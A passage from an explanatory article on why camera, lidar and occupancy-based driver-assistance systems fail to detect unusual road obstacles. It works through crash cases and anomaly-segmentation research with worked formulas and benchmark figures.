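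Poor contrast may have contributed. Fortune (2016) reports Tesla's statement that Autopilot did not detect the white trailer against a bright sky. *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016) reports that Tesla also gave US Senate staff two theories, both of which assume the camera missed the lorry. In one, the radar missed it too, and in the other, the software dismissed the radar echo as false. The investigators recovered images from the car, but none from the crash itself, so they could not check whether the trailer's shape or colour was the main difficulty.

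The second crash happened before sunrise on 1 March 2019, without a bright sky behind the trailer. A 2018 Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph (111 km/h) in Delray Beach, Florida, when a lorry crossed in front of it at about 11 mph. The Tesla's driver had switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact. Again the car neither warned the driver nor braked. It passed under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver died.

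The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* records Tesla's explanation that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" and that its detections never matched the radar data. "Consistently" may mean that the software detected the truck in some images and missed it in others, as would be expected if its scores were close to a threshold. Tesla also told the investigators that it had not designed forward collision warning or AEB to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds. Fortune (2016) reported that Mobileye had broken with Tesla that year, so the Model 3 probably used different vision software from the Williston car.

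In both cases the NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and criticised a design that let drivers disengage from driving. Both crashes happened years ago, so they are weak evidence of what a car built in 2026 can recognise. Some systems may still have the same problem, though. The carmaker's manual cited by 第一财经 lists vehicles standing crosswise among the objects its system may fail to recognise.

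### How one camera estimates distance

A camera that has found an obstacle must also establish how far away it is. Radar measures distance directly, but if a filter has removed the radar echo, a car without lidar depends on the camera. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, give two formulas for estimating distance Z from one image. One uses the object's size:

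Z = f × H / h

Here H is the object's real height, h its height in the image in pixels, and f the camera's focal length, also in pixels. The other formula uses the point where the object touches the road:

Z = f × Y / y

Y is the height of the camera above the road, and y is the distance in pixels from the horizon down to the point where the object touches the road. This formula doesn't require identifying the object, but it assumes a flat road and a known camera position.

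The size formula gives the wrong distance if the software uses the wrong height. For example, a van 1.9 metres tall and 1.6 metres wide might be lying on its side 50 metres ahead of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Its height is now 1.6 metres, which fills 32 pixels in the image. Software that uses the upright height calculates a distance of 1,000 × 1.9 / 32, or about 59 metres. At 106 km/h, a car covers the extra nine metres in about a third of a second. A rock pile has no standard height for the software to use.

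The contact formula fails when an object's lowest visible edge is above the road. In Delray Beach, the trailer's lower edge was 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) above the road. From 50 metres away, a camera mounted at 1.4 metres would see that edge only 6 pixels below the horizon, and the formula would place it about 233 metres away. At 69 mph, the car would reach the trailer in 1.6 seconds, but the time calculated from the estimated distance would be more than seven seconds. Software that found the trailer's wheels, which do touch the road, could avoid this error. Neither Tesla nor the NTSB has published the distances that the car's software calculated. The hanging pole in Anji may have been an even harder case. If the lowest visible part of an object is higher than the camera, it appears above the horizon and the formula gives no distance.

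A neural network does not apply either formula explicitly, so van Dijk and de Croon tested which cue a network called MonoDepth had learned. They pasted cars into road scenes and changed the car's size, vertical position or both. The network still estimated the distance fairly well when only the position changed, but its estimate stayed the same when only the size changed. It relied on the point where the object touched the road, and it needed a strong edge there. A fridge and a dog pasted onto the road appeared in its distance map as flat road. The white underside of a van might give a clear edge against asphalt, but a dark roof in its own shadow might not.

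The network also corrected only partly for the camera tilting up or down, which happens when a car brakes or crosses a bump. In images cropped to imitate this tilt, the network's estimate of the horizon moved by about 71% of the true amount, which changed its estimates of the distance to obstacles. This was one network from the 2010s, and others may use the cues differently.

More recent systems still depend on the camera's position. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that leading single-camera detectors did poorly in simulated scenes when the camera was at a height missing from their training data. The network's direct distance estimates erred in the opposite direction from distances calculated using the ground as a reference, so averaging the two cancelled part of the error. *MonoMIP* (2026) assumes a roughly fixed camera height, and an error of 10 centimetres in that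 height lowered its average precision, a detection score out of 100, by 2 to 3 points. These tests measured errors for vehicles and other ordinary classes. The errors are probably larger for an object with no familiar size and no visible contact with the road.

Software can avoid some of these assumptions by comparing successive images. An object grows in the image as the car approaches, and dividing its height in pixels by the rate at which that height increases gives the time to collision. The calculation does not require the object's real height, so it works for a van on its side as well as for an upright one. But a distant object grows slowly. At 106 km/h, the van in the example above is 16 pixels high at 100 metres and grows by less than a fifth of a pixel between images taken 30 times a second. To measure this growth, the software must track the van through a series of images, but it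 has no box to track if a closed-set detector has classed the van as background.

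## Teaching a camera to flag what it was never trained on

When a closed-set detector classes an overturned van as background, its output contains no sign of the van. Anomaly segmentation instead scores every pixel by how unlike the training data it is. The output therefore always includes scores for the van's pixels, though they may be too low for later stages to act on. The method builds on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel a class such as road, car or vegetation. A detector that draws boxes can do a similar job if its training includes a class for unknown objects.

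Most of these networks learn ordinary traffic from Cityscapes, a set of German street images with 19 classes. Researchers then test them on images with an unfamiliar object in the road, such as a dog or lost cargo, and check whether the anomaly scores are higher on the object than on the rest of the image.

### How the scores work

The oldest method uses the softmax probabilities p(k) that the network already calculates. If even the highest is low, the network has no good explanation for the pixel:

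A = 1 − max p(k)

Entropy is a related score, which rises as the probability spreads more evenly over the classes:

H = −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

For the overturned truck in the earlier table, A is 0.45 and H is 1.14 (the maximum with four classes is 1.39), both high enough to notice. But for the rock pile that got a probability of 0.96 for "truck", A is only 0.04 and H is 0.22, so neither score can be used to detect mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence.

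Energy uses the raw scores s from before the softmax step:

E = −ln Σ exp(s_k)

Lowering every raw score by four leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy by four, so energy can flag an object that scores low for every class. It still fails on the rock pile, which had a high raw score for "truck". The rock pile's energy is −5.04, lower than the overturned truck's −3.00, so by this measure the rocks look more familiar than the truck.

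Outlier exposure changes the training instead. A program cuts objects out of a general dataset such as COCO, pastes them into street scenes and trains the network to be unsure about them. In simplified form, training minimises

L = L_known − λ × H_pasted

where L_known is the usual classification error on the street scene, H_pasted is the average entropy over the pasted pixels, and λ sets how much the pasted pixels count. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, point out that the quality and range of the pasted objects limit how well such methods perform.

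Mask-based methods score regions. Mask2Former, a widely used segmentation network, proposes about 100 regions per image. For each region i it estimates the probability m_i(x) that pixel x belongs to the region and the probability c_i(k) that the region shows class k. A method called Mask2Anomaly flags pixels that no known class claims:

A(x) = 1 − max_k Σ_i c_i(k) × m_i(x)

If the only region covering a pixel has m = 0.9 and its best class has c = 0.3, A is 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73. RbA, short for "Rejected by All", adds up the support for all known classes and flags pixels where the total is low. Scoring regions tends to wrongly flag fewer isolated pixels than scoring each pixel alone.

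A newer method, PixOOD, compares small patches of the image with patches from the training images, using features from DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe a score that amounts to

A(x) = 1 − max_c F_c(x)

where F_c(x) is the share of class c's training patches that fit the class no better than the patch at x. A patch that fits "road" worse than 99% of the road patches in the training data has an F of 0.01 for road. If F is that low for every other class too, A is 0.99.

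### What the benchmarks contain

The 2016 dataset LostAndFound has 1,203 test images of small obstacles on German roads. They include nine objects that do not appear in its training images, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025). *Fishyscapes* (2019) introduced the first public benchmark for how well segmentation networks estimate their own uncertainty in city driving. Its validation sets have 100 images from LostAndFound and 30 Cityscapes images with objects pasted in.

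The 2021 benchmark SegmentMeIfYouCan has 100 test images with unusual objects anywhere in the scene, and a separate set of images of small obstacles on the road, some taken at night or in bad weather. The obstacle set has 327 test images according to *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026), but 412 according to *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026).

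These sets are tiny by the standards of driving. At 30 images a second, all the test images in LostAndFound would last 40 seconds.

They also leave out some of the obstacles that matter most here. Yan and Elger, following earlier work, count an object as out-of-distribution only if it belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, so a van on its side doesn't count because it is still a vehicle. Huang and colleagues make the same point about a fallen tree, which is an obstacle because of where it lies but belongs to a familiar class, vegetation. The obstacle set in SegmentMeIfYouCan avoids this problem by counting any object on the road, known or unknown, but most of its objects are small.

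### What the numbers mean on the road

Most of this research uses two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unfamiliar object, and recall is the share of that object's pixels that the method flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a pixel raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) averages precision over all levels of recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. Scoring pixels at random would give an AP equal to the percentage of pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects, which is often below 1.

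The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the percentage of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged as anomalous when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels.

An FPR95 of 1% sounds excellent. But an image of 2048 by 1024 pixels has about 2.1 million pixels, so 1% means about 21,000 false pixels in every frame. A distant obstacle covers far fewer. By the size formula in the previous section, a box 30 centimetres high, 100 metres from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, has a height in the image of

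h = f × H / Z = 2,000 × 0.3 / 100 = 6 pixels

If the box is as wide as it is high, it covers 36 pixels, and there are nearly 600 false pixels for each of them. Software can discard small scattered regions, but the box is also a small region and could be discarded with them. A van on its side across the lane, 1.6 metres high and 5 metres long, would cover about 3,200 pixels and should be much easier to separate from the noise. Anomalies are rare in lidar data too, making up only 87,499 of the 193.9 million points in the test scans for *ReinSeg* (2026).

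A method can also reach 95% while missing some objects completely. If a test contained that van and four of the boxes, a method could flag every pixel of the van, miss all four boxes and still detect 95.7% of the anomalous pixels. Some benchmarks therefore also score whole objects.

Published figures also usually cover only part of the image, because the standard rules ignore everything outside the road and pavement, such as sky, buildings and trees. Under these rules, de Martino and colleagues measured an AP of 87.46 and an FPR95 of 1.81% for a small version of PixOOD on LostAndFound. When they scored the full frame, AP fell to 0.20 and FPR95 rose to 70.49%, or almost 1.5 million wrongly flagged pixels per image.

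A car could reasonably ignore most of what is off the road, but it would have to find the road itself, whereas the benchmark relies on human labels. A road mask could also remove a hanging pole, because much of the pole may appear against trees or sky.

Scores on the LostAndFound images in Fishyscapes have risen a great deal. The first five rows below come from Yan and Elger's comparison, and the last two from *LARAD* (2026), a method that accounts for the scene's layout.

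| Method | Basis of the score | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Low probability for every class | 6.02 |
| RbA | Regions that all known classes reject | 60.96 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Regions, with pasted outliers in training | 69.41 |
| RbA with outlier exposure | Regions, with pasted outliers in training | 70.81 |
| Yan and Elger | Gaps in the road, checked against text | 75.01 |
| *LARAD* | Layout of the scene | 77.81 |
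| PixOOD | Similarity to training patches | 93.55 |

Yan and Elger claim the highest AP on these images, but PixOOD's is much higher. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan images with unusual objects anywhere in the scene, *LARAD* reports an AP of 96.59 and an FPR95 of 2.51%. Delić and colleagues claim the best results so far on the benchmark's small obstacles.

Comparisons between papers need care because test sets and network versions differ. For example, on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles, Yan and Elger list an AP of 43.4 for maximum softmax, while Varghese and colleagues list 15.7.

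### Looking for what is not road

Nobody can list every possible obstacle, but a road looks fairly similar from one image to the next. Two of the 2026 methods therefore find the road first and then examine whatever interrupts it.

Yan and Elger take a trained Mask2Former network, which produces 100 region outputs, and use the one that consistently picks out the road. Their software draws a polygon around that region and treats any gap inside it as a possible obstacle. It passes each gap to CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to measure how well a picture matches a phrase. If CLIP matches the gap to one of 19 descriptions of familiar things, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road", with a confidence above 0.8, the software gives the gap an anomaly score of 0.05. Otherwise it gives the gap a score of 0.99.

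On the 100 Fishyscapes images from LostAndFound, this approach reached an average precision (AP) of 67.41, compared with 17.20 for the method it builds on. Adding general phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised AP to 75.01. With or without those phrases, a threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels also wrongly flagged 11.20% of the other pixels (FPR95).

The method suits small objects with road on every side. A large vehicle may interrupt the edge of the road instead of leaving a hole in it, in which case the polygon may not enclose the vehicle. This may explain why the method's AP was slightly lower than the earlier method's (92.83 versus 94.13) on the more varied SegmentMeIfYouCan images, where many anomalies are large.

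Varghese and colleagues find the road with SAM 2, a general segmentation network that outlines whatever a user marks with points or boxes. Their software places three points low in the image, where the road should be, and two higher up, where it should not. It also draws a box around the lower 70% of the image. The anomaly score is then one minus the network's confidence that a pixel is road:

A = 1 − σ(ℓ)

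Here ℓ is the network's raw road score, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1, as in the detectors that score each class separately.

The result depends heavily on the points and the box. On LostAndFound, a single point gave an AP of 4.48, the five points gave 24.46, and adding the box gave 71.13. The positions assume a typical forward-facing camera. If a nearby obstacle covers one of the lower points, the software marks the obstacle as road in its prompt to SAM 2.

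Manhole covers, lane markings and shadows can look unlike road and be flagged by mistake. To remove these false alarms, the software uses a second network, Depth Anything V2, to estimate depth from the same image. It compares the median depth inside each suspicious region with that of a ring of road around it, and discards the region if the difference is almost zero. On a set of obstacle videos, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for whole regions, from 23.02 to 33.65. On LostAndFound, the gain was under one point.

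A depth check can remove real obstacles if the depth network misses them, as van Dijk and de Croon's older network missed the fridge. Varghese and colleagues reduce this risk by setting the threshold very low, at one thousandth of the depth range in the image.

The rule that discards any region smaller than 200 pixels is a more serious limit for distant objects. With the camera in the example above, a 30-centimetre box doesn't reach 200 pixels until it is about 42 metres away, which is too close for the car to stop from 106 km/h.

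The complete method had an AP of 71.5 and an FPR95 of 3.2% on LostAndFound, and 51.3 and 3.8% on the small obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan. On the images with anomalies anywhere in the scene, its AP was only 14.6 and its FPR95 was 69.7%. Varghese and colleagues explain that they designed the method for objects on the road surface. That restriction makes sense for most obstacles, but it would probably exclude something like the pole in Anji.

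### Consistency from frame to frame

A flagged region that vanishes in the next frame is a poor basis for braking. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently a method flags obstacles. They took the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a sequence and calculated the share that the method flags in every frame. A method that flagged the whole image would get a perfect score, so they combined this with the same measure for the background.

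Researchers tested 11 existing methods and two new ones on video from Germany, India and China. The better of the new ones, CC-SAM2, adapts SAM 2 to process consecutive frames together. On LostAndFound, its consistency score was 54.15 out of 100. A simple method that processes each image separately and uses only the largest raw score got 52.11, so processing video helped very little there.

It helped more on a new set of 12,480 Chinese frames, where the obstacles are traffic cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins. CC-SAM2 scored 8.28 for consistency and the next best method 1.85, both very low. CC-SAM2's AP was only 2.13, despite a low FPR95 of 3.90%. Judging by the AP of random scores, the obstacles fill about 0.02% of the pixels in these images, so at 95% detection CC-SAM2 flags roughly 200 ordinary pixels for each obstacle pixel.

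Longer sequences did not improve the results. On German video, increasing the input from two frames to eight cut CC-SAM2's average precision from 65.29 to 16.92. The frames were about a third of a second apart, and Rai and colleagues suspect that extra frames would be more useful at a higher frame rate. All the methods had been trained on German streets, and they produced many false positives in the sample images from India, especially in the dark.

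### Training on invented obstacles

Ilyas and colleagues used invented examples to train their box detectors to report unfamiliar objects. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90 types, including penguins and vacuum cleaners. They then used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to add these objects to street scenes, either on empty road or in place of an ordinary object such as a car.

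The generator did not always follow its instructions, and in 1,307 cases it replaced a car with another car. A second network, Grounding DINO, checked each result and corrected the box or label. The final training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 invented objects, and the detector learned "unknown" as one more class.

This approach doesn't seem to depend on guessing the right objects to train on. Twenty of the 90 object types used in training also appeared in the test images. When the researchers removed those 20, the detectors that use no text lost at most 1.5 points of average precision (AP).

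But false detections remain common. On the test set where the detector found 85.2% of the objects, it also drew 471 false boxes, about one for every correct box. On LostAndFound, it found 1,245 objects, missed 683 and drew 2,565 false boxes. It also became slightly worse at detecting ordinary traffic, which a maker would have to weigh against the better chance of finding debris. Average AP for the known classes fell from 40.8 to 38.8, and AP for bicycles fell from 35.8 to 32.3.

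### What text prompts can and cannot solve

An open-vocabulary detector such as Grounding DINO has no fixed list of classes. It searches the image for whatever a text prompt describes, having learned to connect words and images from very large datasets. Such detectors find many road obstacles without training on unusual street scenes. In the comparison by Ilyas and colleagues, an earlier anomaly method had an AP of 8.1 on small obstacles, an open-vocabulary method had 48.5, and the best detector trained on invented obstacles had 57.6. AP for boxes also depends on how closely each box fits the object.

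Text can also improve pixel scores. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) added an image-text model to Mask2Anomaly and raised its AP by 6.4 points on the SegmentMeIfYouCan images where anomalies can appear anywhere in the scene.

But someone still has to choose the wording of the prompt. "Overturned van" may work well if that is what lies ahead, but nobody knows that in advance, so the prompt has to be general. Ilyas and colleagues found that the wording matters even after further training. Changing the name of the unknown class from "OOD" to "anomaly" raised AP from 21.4 to 26.9 on one test set and lowered it from 27.4 to 25.7 on another.

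Methods that use text to remove false alarms have a different weakness. In Yan and Elger's system, if CLIP recognises an overturned van as a car, the van's anomaly score drops to 0.05. This is harmless if another part of the software reports the van, but a closed-set detector may miss it because it is overturned.

Delić and colleagues use text to suppress everything that another network, SAM 3, identifies as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. This removes false alarms such as a drawing on the asphalt, but it could also give a fallen tree the lowest anomaly score in the image. Neither paper tests these examples, but both cases follow from how the filters work. Image-text models greatly reduce dependence on a fixed list, but their users still have to decide which familiar things are safe to ignore.

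### Speed and use in production cars

Large general-purpose networks also need a lot of computing power. The original PixOOD software ran at 4.26 frames a second on an embedded Nvidia computer, the Jetson AGX Orin, using a small version of DINOv2 and images reduced to 640 pixels across. At that rate, a car travelling at 106 km/h covers about seven metres between frames. de Martino and colleagues moved the slowest calculations from the main processor to the graphics chip and optimised the rest, which raised the speed to 75 frames a second, above their target of 25.

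This is good evidence that limited computing power alone need not keep such methods out of cars. But the AP of 87.46 on LostAndFound came from images 2,048 pixels across. At 640 pixels, the distant box from the example above shrinks from six pixels to less than two. The network also divides the image into patches at least 14 pixels wide, so the box would fill only a small part of one. Delić and colleagues warn that PixOOD's patches limit how well it can locate small anomalies.

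None of these papers reports that a production car uses anomaly scores to decide whether to brake. Suppliers are clearly interested, though. Two of the three researchers on the SAM 2 study are at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews the field with road obstacles as its main application, and two of its three authors are at the supplier Continental. Carmakers disclose so little about their software that some may already use such scores.

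## Measuring occupied space without naming the object

An anomaly score marks part of an image as unfamiliar, but it gives no distance and doesn't show whether that part stands up from the road. Another approach drops the question of what the object is. A car cannot drive through an overturned van whatever the software calls it, so it may be enough to measure that something solid fills the lane, and where. Stereo cameras, lidar and some neural networks can supply that measurement:

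| Method | Input | Output | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo matching | Two images taken at the same moment | A distance for each pixel | None in older methods; often lidar distances in learned ones |
| Lidar clustering | Points measured by laser | Groups of points above the road | None |
| Learned occupancy | Camera images, sometimes with lidar | A 3D grid of empty and filled cells, usually with classes | 3D grids built from labelled lidar scans |

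### Distance from two cameras

A stereo system has two cameras side by side, a known distance B apart. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this shift, the disparity d, shrinks as the object gets further away. With the focal length f in pixels, the distance is

Z = f × B / d

To find the disparity d, the software compares small patches of one image with patches along the same row of the other. For cameras 30 centimetres apart with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object 100 metres away has a disparity of 6 pixels. The formula doesn't need the object's real size or the point where it touches the road, so it works for a van on its side. The software then fits a surface to the road and keeps whatever rises above it.

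The error in distance grows with the square of the distance:

ΔZ ≈ Z² × Δd / (f × B)

If the matching is off by a quarter of a pixel, the distance estimate is off by about 1 metre at 50 metres and 4 metres at 100 metres. An error of that size matters little for a van. A 30-centimetre box is harder to measure because it is 6 pixels tall, and any taller matching patch also includes the road behind it.

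Matching also needs visible detail. On a blank white trailer, or a dark one at night, every patch looks much like its neighbours. A horizontal pole also looks the same along its length, so a sideways shift changes little except at the ends. On a wet road, the software may match a reflection and place it below the surface.

### Lidar points above the road

Lidar times a laser pulse on its way to a surface and back, so each point it records has a measured position. To find the road, a simple program picks three points at random, calculates the plane through them and counts how many other points lie within a few centimetres of it. It repeats this many times and keeps the plane with the most points. Where x and y give a point's position on the ground and z its height, the height above the fitted road is

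h = z − (ax + by + c)

The program discards points with h below a limit, say 20 centimetres, and groups the remaining points that lie close together. Each group has a position, a width and a height but no class.

How well this works at a distance depends on how many pulses hit the object. With 0.1 degrees between pulses in both directions, the rows of pulses are about 17 centimetres apart at 100 metres. At that distance, roughly 260 pulses hit a van lying on its side, 5 metres long and 1.6 metres high, while only one or two rows hit a 30-centimetre box. If the program discards everything below 20 centimetres, only the top third of the box counts, and the chance that a row hits that strip is a little over half. A lower limit would keep more of the box, but also more kerbs, bumps and errors in the fitted road.

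Those errors can be large, because lidar measures distant road sparsely. With the sensor 1.8 metres up, neighbouring rows of points are about 11 metres apart at 100 metres. If the road climbs an extra 1% from 50 metres ahead, its surface at 100 metres is half a metre above the fitted plane, and the program reports empty road as an obstacle. If the road dips by the same amount, the program misses the box because it lies below the plane. Fitting the road in short sections reduces the error, but a short section far away may contain only a few rows.

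Detecting hanging objects also requires an upper height limit, to exclude bridges and signs, and an error in the fitted road shifts this limit too. A horizontal pole 15 centimetres thick can fall between two rows at 100 metres.

A lidar has a shorter range for dark surfaces. For a surface wider than the beam, the returning light is proportional to the surface's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance. A lidar that can just detect an 80% reflective surface at 250 metres can detect a 10% reflective one at only about 88 metres. A wet road acts partly as a mirror and reflects much of the pulse away from the sensor, so road points go missing. A pulse that bounces off the road onto a vehicle can also produce a false point below the road surface.

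### Adding up evidence over three frames

One scan is weak evidence, so software often combines several in an occupancy grid. This is a map of the space around the car, divided into cells, with a probability p that each cell is occupied, whatever fills it. Storing this probability as log-odds lets the software update it by addition:

l = ln(p / (1 − p))

l_new = l_old + ln(q / (1 − q))

Here q is the probability of occupation that the latest measurement would give by itself. Suppose that a point inside the cell gives q = 0.7, which adds 0.85, and that a pulse passing through it gives q = 0.4, which subtracts 0.41. Every cell starts at p = 0.5, where l is zero. The pulses hit the van in all three frames but miss the box in the second:

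| Frame | Van: l | Van: p | Box: l | Box: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 0.93 | 1.29 | 0.78 |

If the software treats a cell as occupied only above 0.9, the van's cell counts as occupied at the third frame, but the box's doesn't. At ten scans a second, a car travelling at 106 km/h covers about 6 metres between the first frame and the third. The software has to shift the grid to match that movement, and if it gets the shift wrong, the third hit may land in the neighbouring cell.

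Detection of low objects can be worse than this in a flat grid, which has no separate layers for height. A pulse that passes over the box then counts as evidence that the cell is free. After ten such pulses in ten frames, l is −4.05, and the cell needs eight hits in a row to pass 0.9. The car covers about 21 metres between the first of those hits and the last. Designers can limit how negative l may become, but brief false hits then have more effect. The formula treats errors in different frames as independent, so a false point that recurs in the same cell for three frames also brings the cell to 0.93.

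### What an occupancy network learns

A learned occupancy network can fill in a 3D grid of small boxes, called voxels, from ordinary camera images. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes one called OccOoD. It extracts features from an image, spreads them over the grid, and calculates whether each voxel is empty and, if not, which class fills it.

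The training program compares the output with labelled 3D grids and minimises the sum of four errors:

L = L_geo + L_occ + L_sem + L_ssc

L_geo and L_occ measure errors in predicting which voxels are occupied, at two stages of the network. L_sem measures class errors in the voxels the network selects for closer analysis, and L_ssc measures errors in both shape and class in the final output.

The result is predicted from appearance and is still rough. On SemanticKITTI, a standard dataset of labelled lidar scans, the voxels that OccOoD predicted as occupied overlapped the truly occupied ones by 46.83%, measured the same way as for detection boxes. The overlap was 33.51% for cars, 13.00% for poles and 0.44% for people. These figures don't measure how often the network misses a visible obstacle, because it also has to predict the hidden parts of each scene, but 0.44% for people is still far too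 low to rely on.

In principle, such a network could mark the space an overturned van fills as occupied without knowing what the object is. But it has learned which appearances usually go with occupied space, so if its training data contain no vans on their sides, it may fail to mark the voxels where one lies, much as the network that van Dijk and de Croon tested missed the fridge.

The training labels can also have gaps. If a thin pole or a piece of dark tyre returned no lidar points, the training grid may mark that space as empty, and training then penalises the network for predicting that it is occupied. More driving data will not correct this if every recording car carries the same kind of lidar.

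The list of classes also has some influence. In one street scene that Zhang and colleagues recorded, OccOoD labelled a box on the road as a motorcycle. This is a smaller mistake than it would be for a detector that only names objects, because OccOoD still marked the voxels as occupied. The label could matter, though, if later software predicted that the box would move away as a motorcycle might.

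### Finding unfamiliar objects in three dimensions

OccOoD also gives each voxel an anomaly score. For voxels labelled as a separate object, such as a car or a person, the score compares the voxel's list of class scores l with the average list l̄ for that class:

S = 1 − cos(l, l̄)

S is zero when the two lists have the same proportions and rises as they diverge. The box should therefore stand out if its scores differ from those of typical motorcycles, and it did in this scene. For road, vegetation and other large areas, OccOoD uses entropy, the measure familiar from image methods, but gives it less weight.

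Voxels that the network predicts to be empty automatically get the lowest anomaly score, so the score cannot detect an obstacle that the network has missed entirely. But the rule removes many false alarms. Without it, the main precision measure on one test set fell from 31.83 to 14.86.

Zhang and colleagues tested OccOoD on street images to which a generator had added 26 types of object, and on two recorded sequences containing real ones. Their main measure resembles average precision but tolerates position errors of up to 0.8 or 1.2 metres. The other measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random anomalous voxel scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%.

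| Test set | Unfamiliar objects | AUROC | Precision measure, 0.8 m | Precision measure, 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA-KITTI | Generated | 65.50 | 17.15 | 31.83 |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | Generated | 47.90 | 12.84 | 46.28 |
| VAA-STU | Real | 65.37 | 3.05 | 11.39 |

On one of the generated sets, the AUROC was slightly worse than guessing. On the real obstacles, OccOoD's precision measure at 1.2 metres was almost the same as that of the older network it builds on (11.39 versus 11.32). The generated objects also have no measured position, so the researchers estimated their distances with a depth network and adjusted the estimates to match lidar points. Using estimated distances is a good reason to allow some error in position, but it makes the figures harder to interpret.

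Lidar methods start from measured points, and recent ones do better. *ReinSeg* uses lidar and eight cameras to score each lidar point on STU, a dataset of real, unexpected objects on roads. It reached an average precision of 35.67%, compared with 27.54% for the best earlier method, which used lidar alone. Some image methods work poorly when applied to lidar. RbA, for example, reached only 1.64% with one lidar network, far below its score on street images.

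The better ranking still leaves many false alarms. At 95% detection, *ReinSeg* wrongly flags 10.61% of ordinary points, down from 34.85% for the earlier method. That comes to about 10,500 false points per scan, against about 42 correct ones. Nearly all the false points, 19.84 million of 20.55 million across the test, lie on the road surface. Fitting the road first, as the older clustering method does, might remove many of them, with the usual risk of removing low objects too.

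The cameras seem to contribute less than the paper claims. A version with the same extra layers but no images reached 32.99%, so the images account for less than 3 of the 8 points gained. Using images from another place on the same drive lowered the result only to 34.96%.

The test also covers only points between 2.5 and 50 metres from the car. At 106 km/h, a car would have to begin braking at the far edge of that range, before the software had time to confirm anything. Because the test scores lidar points, an object that returned none cannot count as a miss.

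### The Anji pole and a better-documented crash

The suspended utility pole in Anji is the most difficult obstacle among the Chinese cases. It might hang between lidar rows, offer little for stereo matching and have no contact with the road. 第一财经 lists the crash but does not give the car's model, sensors or speed, or any explanation from the maker, so its account does not show whether the sensors missed the pole or the software discarded it. After another crash on the list, in which a Hyptec car hit a works vehicle, the maker replied that its manual already listed such vehicles as irregular obstacles that the system might not recognise.

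第一帮帮团's *53万新能源车智驾撞电线杆，车主质疑雷达失效* (2026), a post by a consumer-affairs programme, describes a car's crash into an ordinary roadside pole in Quanzhou on 20 June 2026, without naming the brand. The owner had bought the car for about 530,000 yuan less than three weeks earlier. The dealer said that scanning might have limits with cylindrical objects, and that the exact cause would have to wait for the maker's report.

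Vaielettrico's *Il palo è arrotondato* appears to describe the same crash and identifies the car as a Zeekr 9X with five lidars. With driver assistance on, the car drifted towards the edge of the road and hit the pole. Zeekr's after-sales staff suggested that the pole's round surface might have scattered the laser pulses. The owner cited the company's claim that the car could detect objects larger than 75 centimetres at up to 300 metres.

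The explanation seems weak. Concrete and most paints scatter light in all directions, so a round surface sends some of it back, and part of a cylinder always faces the sensor. A thin pole returns few points at long range, but a 30-centimetre pole at 120 metres spans about the same angle as a 75-centimetre object at 300 metres, and the car would have been much closer than 120 metres before it hit the pole.

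Zeekr did not confirm the dealer's account. According to Soha's *Zeekr 9X gặp tai nạn khi chạy ở chế độ hỗ trợ*, the company said the car's data showed several requests for the driver to take over before the crash, but the owner said there was no warning. If Zeekr is right, the system had detected a problem, though not necessarily the pole. The drift also means the steering failed first, as in the August crash into sand-filled barrels.

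### The Li L9 and the vans on a billboard

The opposite mistake occurred with a Li L9, a Chinese SUV with lidar. The car braked to a stop on a motorway because of photographs of two vans on a billboard above the road. The owner said that another car then hit it from behind. Nobody reported an injury.

CarExpert writes that the lidar detected the vans, but the same article quotes a spokesperson for the brand as saying the safety system had "mistakenly identified an advertisement image as a real vehicle". Lidar measures shape, and a billboard is a flat panel whatever is printed on it, so the software almost certainly recognised the vans in the camera image.

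The lidar may still have contributed. It could have measured a solid surface at about the right distance, and the software might have taken this as confirmation of the vans. The maker did not name any sensor in its statement, so each sensor's role is unclear. Whether or not the lidar contributed, a reliable check of the panel's height above the road should have prevented the braking.

### Lidar or cameras alone

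Carmakers disagree about whether cars need lidar. Tesla, which planned in 2016 to make radar a primary sensor, now relies on cameras alone. Many Chinese carmakers fit lidar, and some sell the same model with and without it.

One argument for using cameras instead of lidar is that a car needs them anyway to see lane markings, traffic lights and brake lights. Camera pixels are also usually closer together than lidar points, so a distant box that gets one row of laser points may cover several rows of pixels. A network trained on enough video might learn to estimate distance and occupied space well. Dropping lidar also lowers the cost and removes one source of contradictory measurements.

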